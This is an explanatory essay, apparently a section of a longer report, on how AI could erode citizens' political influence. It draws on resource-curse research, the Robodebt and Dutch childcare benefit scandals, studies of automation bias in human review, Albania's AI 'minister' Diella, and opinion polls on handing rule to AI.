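In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic, both in the Middle East and elsewhere. He suggested three reasons. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and spending high, which reduces the demand for accountability. They can also pay for stronger security forces. And growth based on oil may not bring the changes in education and work that help democracy develop.

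Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this finding in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Comparing countries with one another can mislead, since a country with oil and a dictator might have had a dictator without the oil. They instead followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases from the nineteenth century, and tested whether each became more authoritarian as it relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such tendency, and some of their tests suggested that resources had slightly helped democracy.

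In a 2014 reply, Jørgen Andersen and Ross found that oil hindered moves to democracy only after governments took over the industry in the 1970s and collected the money themselves. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit. This explanation is plausible, but it narrows the original claim considerably. It also suggests that the effect of AI wealth on a government will depend on how much of that wealth the government receives.

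Norway is the standard exception. When it discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905 and had a capable, mostly honest civil service. It saved much of the income in a public fund that was worth over $1.7 trillion by 2025, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. A 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly strong democracies did not. This is encouraging for today's democracies, but Norway gets only about 30% of its government revenue from oil, and its people still do the country's work. Its success in managing a windfall therefore doesn't show that a democracy can survive when the government no longer needs its citizens' labour.

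Oil states also differ widely in how they treat their people. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which earned about as much from natural resources per person, slightly over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109 and most people there remained very poor. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, claims that most citizens of states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but Oman's record contradicts this.

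Eibl and Hertog attribute much of the difference to the threat of revolt, which led most of the Gulf monarchies, especially Oman, to build welfare states. This matches the formula, because rulers who did not need their people's taxes still spent money on welfare to reduce the risk of losing power. Omanis gained clinics and schools, but not the right to replace their ruler.

### From oil to AI

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply the oil comparison to AI. They argue that governments invest in schools, roads and reliable courts because these make workers more productive, which increases tax revenue. Software companies pay high salaries and serve free meals because they compete for scarce skills. Once AI can do the same work for less, these investments stop paying for themselves, and Drago and Laine expect powerful organisations to stop making them.

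A government that no longer needs skilled workers has less reason to pay human teachers, even though most parents would probably prefer them. This is one answer to the common objection that people will always want humans to do certain jobs.

Drago and Laine also suggest treating it as a warning sign if a large share of government revenue comes from taxes on AI companies and their customers. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. If taxes on AI companies and their customers supplied a similar share elsewhere, governments there would face incentives similar to Saudi Arabia's.

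In some respects AI could have a stronger effect than oil. An oil state still needs people to run its wells, offices and army, and it has a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. AI might take over the offices and the army as well, and it would not run out. Drago and Laine think a country could avoid this outcome through institutions strong enough to share the wealth, as in Norway, or an economy that still depends on human work. They have little hope that fear of revolt would push a government to reform, as in Oman, because a government with AI surveillance and drones would have less to fear.

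The comparison with oil states could fail in several ways. It depends on AI replacing most workers, but the optimists described in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* expect people to move into jobs in which AI makes them more productive. Workers who remain necessary would keep their leverage. A government can also seize the oil under its territory, whereas an AI company can move its profits abroad. And oil states sell mainly to foreign customers, but if people everywhere lost their wages, it is less obvious who would buy what AI produced. Drago and Laine answer that governments, companies and rich individuals could trade with each other, since they would still want land, energy, machines and security.

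The biggest problem with comparing AI to oil wealth is that every oil state has still needed human workers, soldiers and officials. The evidence from oil states is disputed, but it gives some reason to worry that governments become less accountable as they need citizens less. It does not show how far this would go if governments hardly needed citizens at all.

### Governments that shrink

Kulveit and colleagues describe governments that become powerful and indifferent. Samuel Hammond describes a second route, in which governments become weak and other organisations take over their functions. *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) presents this as the default outcome if the American government adapts to AI at its usual slow pace.

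Hammond starts from the idea that institutions are shaped by practical difficulties, such as finding information, striking bargains and enforcing rules. Cities once licensed taxis because passengers had no other way to judge a driver. Then ride-hailing apps let passengers rate drivers and track their trips. Hammond says that in New York, taxis' share of trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years, and much of the power to set the rules moved from a public commission to Uber and its competitors.

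Hammond expects AI to do the same to many other public services. In his timeline, AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts by the early 2030s, so businesses turn to private arbitration, where an AI judge can decide a case in an afternoon. Regulators cannot keep up with economic activity, and consumers rely on private safety ratings instead. Tax revenue declines as income moves from wages to capital and AI accountants make everyone's finances harder to audit. Later, families leave state schools for AI tutors, neighbourhoods buy their own security drones, and the federal government mostly manages contracts. After 2040, some cities turn themselves into company towns.

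People choose each of these services because it is better than the public one. Nobody votes to abolish the government, and elections continue, but they decide less. Hammond sees advantages in private provision because competition and contracts give companies a reason to behave well, and dissatisfied customers can leave. But customers can leave only if they have somewhere better to go and enough money to move. Families in a company town could not vote out the owner who set their rents and policed their streets.

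His dates are openly speculative, and the taxi example supports him less than it first appears to. New York City lost control of the market for several years, but regained some of it in 2018, when its council limited the number of ride-hailing vehicles and authorised minimum pay for their drivers. It could do this because the cars still had to use the city's streets and the drivers were visible local workers with a cause that voters understood. A government would find it much harder to regain control of something like private arbitration, where proceedings are usually confidential and the parties have agreed to stay out of court.

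Kulveit and colleagues imagine governments amply funded by AI profits, whereas Hammond expects tax revenue to fall. Carvalho explains how the tax base could disappear. A family that owns a car factory now pays tax on its profits, its payroll and what it buys. If it converted the factory to make robots that grew its food and cleaned its house, it would have few transactions left to tax. Governments outside the United States might also struggle to tax American AI companies that report their profits in tax havens. The two routes could therefore occur in different countries. The home states of AI companies could grow rich enough to ignore their citizens, while other states became too poor to serve theirs.

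### Would aligned AI warn people?

If AI systems are honest with their users, a minister could ask one whether a new policy would make her government less answerable to voters, and voters could ask the same question. People would then see their influence declining and could act while they still controlled the systems. Anyone who expects citizens to lose influence this way has to explain why people would fail to notice the decline or to act on it in time.

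One reply is that people often fail to act on a danger they understand. Governments have had detailed scientific warnings about climate change for decades, but their collective response is still too small. A chief executive whose AI system warned her that automation was weakening democracy might believe it and continue anyway, because if she stopped alone, she would only lose customers to her competitors. A campaign can also manipulate people without lying, by carefully selecting true statements.

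The effect of the warning also depends on whose AI gives it. An aligned system serves the people responsible for it, so a ministry's system might tell ministers accurately how much they could take from citizens without losing power. Citizens with honest AI of their own could organise more effectively, which would raise *p* in the formula. The objection is convincing against the idea that societies will lose control without noticing, but it gives less reason to think that those who benefit from the change would agree to stop it. Its force therefore depends on whether the warning reaches citizens early enough for them to use the powers they have.

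### Could voters tax AI owners in time?

Voters still have a great deal of power and could use it now to secure a share of AI wealth. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, responds to the worry about gradual disempowerment that the remedies are political: "Humans will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI."

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) surveys policies for sharing income as automation advances from AI as a tool, to AI performing some essential tasks unaided, to AI performing all of them. *Position* favours a tax on tokens, the small units of text by which companies measure language model use, and argues that governments should pass it before they lose the incentive to do so.

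An early tax on AI tokens would help, but citizens could still lose influence. A government that lived on the tax would be a rentier state, funded by AI companies rather than by taxes on its citizens. It would need those companies to prosper, and a later parliament could keep the tax while cutting the payments to citizens. Carvalho expects AI companies to bargain over new taxes and gain influence over what the money pays for. Drago and Laine add that a country that taxed AI heavily to fund a basic income might fall behind one that did not.

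How citizens receive income may matter as much as how much they receive. If they owned shares in AI companies directly, a government would have to confiscate property to cut off their income, which is harder than reducing a benefit in an annual budget. But owning wealth does not guarantee keeping power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of England's landed aristocrats, who held most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

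The political remedy is strongest if voters adopt it while governments still depend on their work. Nobody knows how long that dependence will last, and the early stages of losing it may not feel urgent. Kulveit and colleagues reproduce a simplified model in which wages rise for a time as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete. Voters in such an economy would have the most leverage while their wages were still rising and they saw little reason to act.

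### A few rulers or none

Many critics accept that ordinary citizens could lose power but doubt that humanity as a whole would. They argue that companies run by AI would still have human shareholders, and that well-aligned systems would do what those shareholders wanted. If the economy began to produce things that no human valued, shareholders could order their companies to stop, and politicians could win elections by promising to make the shareholders do so. On this view, the likely result is rule by a few rich people. Carvalho similarly considers the human elite that controls AI a more pressing danger than AI that escapes control.

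Defenders of the thesis answer that owners already understand little about the decisions behind their returns, and that AI would make those decisions faster and more complicated. An owner who insisted on reviewing them might lose to one who did not. After years of this, the remaining owners might have large incomes but almost no practical say in their companies.

The critics currently have the stronger argument. Companies pay shareholders who do not understand everything the company does, and the owners' legal claim on the profits gives them a strong incentive to keep some control. Kulveit and colleagues describe pressures that could eventually weaken that claim, but they give no concrete scenario in which every group of powerful people loses control through a series of plausible steps. Their case for a loss of democratic control is considerably stronger, because it requires only that most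 people lose their leverage.

Whether a few owners keep control or lose it too might not matter much to most citizens, who would have lost democratic control either way, but it does affect the choice of remedy. If the danger is rule by a few, competition law and wider ownership address it directly, and an AI-enabled coup is also a concern because it could produce the same result much faster. If even the owners could lose control, wider ownership would not be enough.

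### Attempts to model and measure the thesis

The thesis has reached the general public. In October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest* quoted a researcher who called it "a civilization-scale problem". Researchers have begun to make the thesis more precise, but have mostly studied individuals and culture, where data are easier to find than in politics.

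*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models one person who takes advice from an AI system. The person's disempowerment score is what they could have achieved without an adviser minus what they can expect to achieve after relying on one, both judged by the goals they had at the start. In an invented example, someone who could have reached 60 alone and now expects 45 has a score of 15. A helpful adviser lowers the score. Under the model's assumptions, as the adviser's influence grows, the person can secure less by ignoring it, even if their goals have not changed. For instance, a minister who had relied on one system for ten years might still know what she wanted but no longer have the staff to achieve it any other way. The model leaves out cases in which the advice changes the person's goals.

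*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants. Taking an assistant's advice counts only if it leaves people with, for example, a distorted picture of reality or value judgements that are not really their own. The study also suggests that people will compete with other people who use AI before they compete with independent AI systems. In politics, this implies that citizens would first lose influence to lobbyists and officials with better AI. But researchers cannot tell from these conversations whether a government has become less responsive to those users.

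*Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes a national index of human influence over culture. It combines four scores: what share of the most widely consumed material people create, how much of the selection and distribution they control, how much they interact with each other instead of with AI, and how diverse AI-produced culture is compared with what people made before. Each country chooses how much weight to give each score. Suppose a country scored 0.5, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.6. With equal weights, its index would be 0.50. If it reduced the weight on selection and distribution to 0.1 and gave the other scores 0.3 each, its index would rise to 0.56, although nothing about its culture had changed. A government could therefore choose weights that make it look good.

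Political influence is also hard to measure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale from 0, for no meaningful human agency, to 1, for strong human influence, but doesn't specify how that influence is divided among people, so an oligarchy and a democracy might receive the same score. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how complex legislation has become, how much AI systems contribute to policy and legal decisions, and how effectively democratic procedures still influence results.

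Finance ministries could already publish the share of revenue that comes from AI companies, which would show whether a government's incentives were changing. To learn whether its behaviour had changed too, researchers would have to compare what different groups of voters want with what the government does, and repeat the comparison as AI spreads. Carvalho cites several studies which found that wealthy Americans already have far more influence over policy than the middle class or the poor, so researchers would also need to separate the effect of AI from this existing imbalance.

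## How officials could come to approve whatever software decides

Hollowing could begin in a government office long before it affects national politics. Software proposes decisions, the law requires an official to check them, and the official approves almost all of them because there is no time to review them properly. Official inquiries in Australia and the Netherlands have examined benefit systems in which human checks failed even though both governments still needed their citizens' work and taxes. Both systems were simple, so these cases show how review can fail but are not evidence of what advanced AI could do.

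### Robodebt

Australia reduces some benefits when a claimant earns money, and it calculates the reduction separately for each fortnight. The Department of Human Services used to compare the earnings claimants declared with those employers reported to the tax office. A mismatch only started an inquiry. Each year staff chose the 20,000 or so files that seemed most likely to involve an overpayment. An officer read each file, contacted the claimant and, if necessary, asked the employer for exact payment records.

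In 2015 the government began to replace these checks with the scheme now known as Robodebt. The Royal Commission that later investigated it describes the process in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). When software found a mismatch, the claimant received a letter with instructions to explain it online. If the claimant did not reply, or accepted the employer's figure, the software spread the earnings evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year. It then raised a debt for any fortnight in which this average was high enough to reduce the benefit.

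Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights of full-time work and honestly claimed benefit for the other 13, when she earned nothing. The software would divide her correct annual total of A$26,000 by 26 and wrongly assign A$1,000 of income to every fortnight, including those in which she had no job.

From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, about the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year. In pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact. The designers left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those the online system had dealt with. The debt notices did not explain the calculation.

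About 526,000 people received debt notices, according to ACS, the professional body for Australia's technology workers. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.75 billion in debts. The Royal Commission found that the debts had contributed to the suicides of two young men and was confident that there had been other such deaths.

Several institutions could have stopped the scheme earlier. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful, but the proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded in April 2017 that the system followed the law, and ministers used his report to answer critics. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled another department while preparing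 the proposal, and that a second had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

Some claimants appealed to a tribunal and won because its members ruled that average earnings could not prove a debt. The department corrected those claimants' cases but kept averaging everyone else's earnings. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, which made them easier to ignore.

The courts forced a change after two claimants sued in 2019. The Solicitor-General advised that September that averages alone could not establish a debt, and in November the government stopped relying on them. By then the scheme had run for about four years, and almost three years had passed since newspapers reported its mistakes. In June 2026 a judge approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, bringing the total cost to more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions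 as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The government had expected to save A$1.7 billion from the package of measures that included Robodebt.

A consultant who studied the software for the Royal Commission found that it was a "relatively basic" automation system with no AI, according to The New Daily (2023). An officer with time to look at the student's payslips would have seen the mistake, but the department had removed officers from most cases to save money.

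### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, officials did review individual files. From 2012, the tax authority, which pays parents a childcare benefit, treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a form incorrectly or paid too little of their own share of the cost. NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020) adds that parents lost the benefit without being told why, and that officials regarded dual nationality as suspicious. Many had to repay everything they had ever received, sometimes because of a tiny mistake.

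Officials used software to help choose whom to investigate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a program that gave each application a risk score, using factors that included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the program did not show them why a score was high. An official who opens a file marked as risky, with no stated reason to check, will probably look for faults. Under the authority's strict reading of the law, even a small fault could ruin a family.

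The program adjusted its scores by learning from past data, which made it more sophisticated than Robodebt's arithmetic, but it was still an ordinary statistical model with one narrow task. It caused only part of the harm, since officials launched some fraud investigations without it and applied the repayment rule themselves.

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 parents as deliberate fraudsters. One couple's debt grew from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two daughters into care, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024). Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) puts the number of children removed from affected families at over 1,600, but a later inquiry found at least 3,532, according to NL Times' *Dutch child benefits scandal led to thousands of forced family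 separations*.

The national ombudsman criticised the authority's methods in 2017, but the highest administrative court let it demand full repayment for small mistakes until October 2019. Journalists and a few members of parliament kept raising the issue. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee found that ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges had all played a part, according to Dutch News' *'Unparalleled wrong' was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). The government resigned the following month, more than eight years after the harsh treatment began.

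Michiel van Nispen (2024), who chaired a second parliamentary inquiry into how this could have happened, said that all three branches of the state had been blind. Parliament had helped create the problem, but it also forced the correction, as the courts did in Australia. In both countries, correction depended on outsiders who could examine the evidence without accepting the agency's account of it.

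### Would accuracy be enough?

Robodebt and the Dutch system were both inaccurate, and a system that made few mistakes would have spared most of these families. But the philosopher John Danaher argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that even an accurate system could lack legitimacy, which gives a government the right to impose decisions on people. He uses "algocracy" to mean government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part. Algocracy doesn't require a machine to seize power, and officials may still sign every decision.

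Danaher argues that public decisions are legitimate only if they come from a procedure that people can take part in and understand. He thinks growing reliance on algorithms reduces their ability to do either, and so threatens legitimacy even when it improves the decisions. He adapts this argument from the philosopher David Estlund's objection to rule by experts. Estlund thinks governments owe citizens reasons they can follow, so being more likely to get good results does not entitle experts to rule.

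Someone who judges governments only by their results will reject the first premise. Danaher responds that such a person might also have to accept cruelty to witnesses if it made verdicts more accurate. He thinks both results and procedures matter, so a large gain in accuracy could still count in an algorithm's favour.

Danaher argues that a state that treats people as equals must let them examine and challenge the factors behind a decision, although they need not understand every line of code. This is his reply to critics who might say that a rough understanding is enough, and that taxpayers, for example, need to know only that a program picks out likely tax evaders. He doubts that better design will usually let people examine and challenge these factors, because companies and governments keep many programs secret, developers cannot always explain what a machine-learning system has learned,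 and a decision may depend on many programs working together.

Danaher does not want governments to abandon algorithms. An understaffed tax office could use them to catch more evaders, and a carefully designed program might treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do. But he is pessimistic about keeping these benefits while preserving people's ability to take part.

His argument is most convincing when the government takes something from a particular person, as it did from Robodebt's victims. Any of them could have followed the calculation, but they could not challenge it because the government had not shown it to them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language and publish their rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine. These measures would have quickly exposed the averaging. They would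 help much less with a system whose reasoning even experts could not follow, which is the case that worries Rost.

### Experiments on human review

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias* (2012), Kate Goddard and colleagues combined the results of earlier experiments, mostly in medicine, and found that wrong advice from a computer raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%.

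Evidence from government is more mixed. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made decisions about teachers' jobs using a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second, they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

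The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no special deference to the algorithm. It also found no sign that they followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, then recent news, had made officials more alert to discrimination. These results are good evidence that officials don't automatically trust a computer more than a colleague, but they don't show that officials reliably catch bad advice, since people can defer too much to computers and colleagues alike.

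A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed a test outside the laboratory. Staff on a child-protection hotline used a program that scored the risk to each child, and for a time it displayed some incorrect scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong. The staff had other information to compare with the score, including what the caller had told them. Dutch officials reviewing an unexplained risk score had less information to compare it with.

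Language models may be harder to check because they give fluent reasons for wrong answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. All of them could consult a language model's advice on six cases, but for half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the other half. The study was small and its participants were not officials, but they were trained professionals who often followed wrong advice they were free to ignore.

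Together, these studies suggest that review works best when reviewers have independent information and enough time to use it, neither of which a legal duty to review provides.

### When a reviewer excuses a bad system

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require or encourage such oversight. He argues that people mostly cannot do the job these policies give them, and that the policies can make things worse because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the agency can blame the official, who may have had little chance of noticing the mistake.

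Robodebt's defenders also presented claimants as a safeguard. When the Ombudsman asked how income averaging could be lawful, senior officials answered that people had an opportunity to correct the figures. This made the scheme look acceptable, although most people in the pilots had not responded.

Removing human reviewers is no solution either. ACS reported that the Royal Commission called the removal of human intervention "a key factor in the harm it did". Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show that the algorithm suits the task and provide evidence that the planned form of human review works. The public or its representatives could then reject the plan.

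An invented example shows how much difference this could make. An official reviews 200 cases a day, the system gets 5% of them wrong, and the official catches three errors in ten. If *N* is the number of cases, *e* the system's error rate and *c* the share of errors the official catches, the number of wrong decisions that pass is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*) = 200 × 0.05 × 0.7 = 7

Each day the system makes ten mistakes, the official stops three, and seven families receive a wrong decision. Over 220 working days that comes to 1,540 wrong decisions, all with an official's approval. In an eight-hour day without breaks, the official has 2.4 minutes for each case.

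Doubling the share of errors the official catches, from 30% to 60%, would reduce the seven wrong decisions to four. Halving the system's error rate would reduce them to 3.5. But officials who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for them. If the error rate were halved to 2.5% and the official then caught only one error in ten, 4.5 wrong decisions would get through each day. That is still fewer than seven, so a service can become more accurate while human control over it weakens. Voters who saw only the improvement would have little reason to object.

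### How far public agencies rely on AI

Public agencies are adopting AI quickly, but most published figures count tools and users, not how much agencies depend on them. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (US Government Accountability Office, 2025) found that 11 agencies reported 571 uses of AI in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, rose from 32 to 282. In Britain, 20,000 civil servants tried Microsoft's AI assistant for three months in late 2024 and said it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. A tool that summarises meetings and a tool that recommends who should lose a benefit each count as one use in the US totals, so those totals give little indication of who makes decisions.

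The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages the US government's buildings and much of its purchasing, introduced AI while it was cutting staff. In March 2025 it gave a chatbot called GSAi to about 1,500 employees. In August it announced USAi, a free platform where other federal agencies can use AI models to write code, summarise documents and answer questions. In September the Associated Press reported that the GSA was asking hundreds of dismissed employees, who had managed government workspaces, to come back. AI may not have taken over their work, but the agency had discovered that it still needed them. It could try to rehire them because they had been gone for only about seven months.

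Australia's experience suggests that safeguards can lag behind the systems they are meant to govern. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government accepted all of the Royal Commission's recommendations, at least in principle, and promised to consider a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. An opinion article in The New Daily (April 2026) complained that nothing had changed. It also claimed that people who challenge certain automated decisions can only have the case sent back for the system to decide again. If so, a claimant could win an appeal without a person ever making the decision.

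### Telling hollowing from ordinary delegation

Ministers have long relied on engineers, doctors and statisticians whose work they cannot follow in detail. They remain in control because they can seek a second opinion, replace an adviser and check the results. Using AI under the same conditions would be ordinary delegation. Hollowing happens when officials formally keep these powers but do not or cannot use them. Albania announced its AI "minister" publicly, but no one announces hollowing, so outsiders would have to detect it from how an agency behaves.

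One sign that officials are approving whatever software decides is how rarely they overrule it. From 2014, a computer program in Poland's job centres sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could receive. Staff could change the result, but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to figures published by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. A rate that low could mean that staff were rubber-stamping the results or that the system was usually right. Three hypothetical offices, each reviewing 200 cases a day, show why the rate alone is not enough to tell which.

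| Office | Errors the system makes | Errors officials catch | Overrule rate | Wrong decisions that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 1.5% | 0 |
| B | 10 | 3 | 1.5% | 7 |
| C | 30 | 3 | 1.5% | 27 |

To tell these offices apart, an agency could give a random sample of cases to experienced staff who do not see the system's answer. It could also slip cases with known errors into the daily pile and count how many the reviewers catch. Both methods take staff time, but without them an agency cannot know whether its reviewers are useful.

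An agency should also be able to run the service without the system. It could test this by switching the system off in one office for a week. If staff could still handle urgent cases, even slowly, the government could reject the system or change supplier. The minister's right to withdraw the system would be of little practical use if payments stopped during the test.

Successful appeals provide evidence from outside the agency, but their number can mislead. Robodebt's victims won cases at the tribunal for years without changing how the department treated anyone else. A better measure is how long an agency takes to change its rule after losing on a point that affects many people. The Royal Commission recommended that officials report such rulings to senior staff and that the tribunal's successor publish them, which would let outsiders measure the delay. A fall in successful appeals would be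 reassuring only if the tribunal decided cases without using the agency's system.

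## Giving final authority to AI by choice

No country has yet knowingly given AI final authority over its government. But in September 2025, the Albanian government and a small Japanese party each announced that AI would take a post normally held by a person. In both cases, much less changed than the announcement suggested.

### Albania's AI minister

On 11 September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his new cabinet. Diella had started that January as a chatbot on the government's online services portal. According to MercoPress' *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025), it would manage and award all public contracts and make the process "100% free of corruption". Albanians had reason to want an official who could not take a bribe, because several ministers from Rama's governments had faced corruption charges.

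Diella had no such power under the law. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that Albania's constitution requires every minister to be a natural person. The president's decree of 12 September made Rama responsible for Diella's "establishment and functioning", according to Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*, and the later decree appointing the ministers left Diella out. The Albanian Government's list of the cabinet mentions Diella only under Rama's name. Parliament approved the cabinet's programme with 82 of 140 votes after a 25-minute session, Fortune (2025) reported, and the opposition boycotted the vote. The opposition leader, Sali Berisha, said his party would take the decree to the Constitutional Court, according to Periskopi's *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional*.

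A month after the announcement, DW found no evidence that Diella made any real decisions, and an Albanian IT specialist called it "just a chatbot". By November 2026 the plan had become more modest. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* describes a system in which AI analyses risks and prepares documents, while Diella keeps a file on each business so that firms no longer have to collect paperwork for every bid. Rama also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, to work on procurement. According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he said losing bidders would be able to check every page of the process by hand, which he called "contrary to what was said at the beginning". If the government keeps that promise, Diella will be on the tool pathway.

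The widespread story that Diella took a bribe began as a joke on a Croatian satirical website (Karaj, 2026, *How “Diella” Was Used by the Russian Pravda Network to Spread Disinformation*). A Russian propaganda network published it as news, and the speaker of Russia's lower house repeated it to President Putin.

The real investigation concerns senior officials at the agency that built Diella, whom prosecutors accuse of taking kickbacks to rig tenders for a criminal group. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports charges against the agency's director and deputy director, although prosecutors had not indicted anyone by August, and the contracts in question did not include Diella's own development. Even though software cannot take bribes, the people who maintain it might, so a government that let Diella award contracts would give some effective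 control to whoever could change its code or data.

### A party with an AI leader

Shinji Ishimaru, a former mayor who had come second in the 2024 election for governor of Tokyo, founded the party Path to Rebirth in January 2025. All 42 of its candidates lost in the Tokyo assembly election that June, and all ten lost in the upper house election in July. Ishimaru quit, and Koki Okumura, a 25-year-old doctoral student, won the contest to succeed him. Okumura then announced that the new leader would be AI.

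Okumura would be the leader in name. According to TRT World's *Japan political party turns to AI leadership after founder quits*, the AI would decide matters such as how to divide the party's resources among its members, but would not tell them what to do politically. The party also had no policy platform, so the AI would have little power over anyone outside it. Okumura had not yet worked out when or how the arrangement would start.

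Six months later, members were still voting on whether to invest in developing the AI. Aya Yoshida, who had stood for the party in two national elections, voted against the investment and announced on 22 March 2026 that she was leaving. The Japanese news site J-CAST (2026) reports that she thought an AI leader made it unclear who was responsible for decisions, and that she wanted to take responsibility herself.

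Her complaint applies to governments as well. If a person is legally responsible for an AI system's decisions, as Rama is in Albania, that person needs the power to overrule them, so the AI does not have final authority. If nobody is responsible, citizens who suffer from a bad decision have nobody to sue or vote out. A country could deliberately accept that lack of recourse, but neither Albania nor Path to Rebirth has done so.

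Another new Japanese party, Team Mirai, uses AI to interview voters about policy and collect their suggestions, but its politicians make the decisions. It won 11 seats in the lower house in February 2026 (Sanders and Schneier, 2026, *Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It*). This shows that a party can build its appeal around AI without offering to hand over power. It doesn't show that voters prefer AI as a tool, because the two parties differed in too many other ways.

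### What people tell pollsters

A survey published by Spain's IE University in 2021 seemed to show considerable support for AI rule. The university asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI system with access to their data. In Europe, 51% were in favour, including 66% of respondents in Spain, but 69% of those in the United Kingdom were against. Outside Europe, 75% of Chinese respondents supported the idea and 60% of Americans opposed it.

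The survey question combined two proposals, reducing the number of politicians and having AI make laws. Suppose that of 100 people, 30 want fewer politicians and do not much care what replaces them, while 21 want AI to make laws. The survey would show 51% support, even though most supporters mainly wanted fewer politicians. The AI would also have shared the parliament with human members, who might have been able to outvote it.

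The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies public involvement in technology, runs regular international surveys called Global Dialogues. It has asked respondents whether AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. Someone who has a low opinion of those representatives could easily say yes and still want to choose the next ones.

A 2026 poll by Blue Rose Research, an American polling firm, asked about something closer to a complete handover. *Rule by AI* (Koenfucius, 2026) reports that two thirds of respondents rejected a future in which people would live like well-cared-for "pet dogs", in comfort but with little control. Six in ten rejected a benevolent superintelligence that prevents harm. The mention of dogs probably made the first future less attractive, so the second result is more useful. The 2021 and 2026 polls asked about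 very different arrangements, so they do not show that opinion has turned against AI.

None of these survey answers would amount to consent. A patient who consents to an operation knows what the surgeon will do and what could go wrong, and can change her mind until it begins. The people surveyed were judging an AI system that did not exist, without knowing what powers it would have or how anyone could remove it, and their answers had no consequences for them. Opposition to AI rule is also weak evidence of how people would vote after living with a system that worked well.

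People who lose an ordinary vote have a reason to accept the result, because they can try to win the next one. A permanent handover to AI would remove that reason, even if a referendum approved it. If 51% voted in favor, the other 49% could never reverse the decision, and neither could members of the majority who changed their minds.

### Alexander's case for handover

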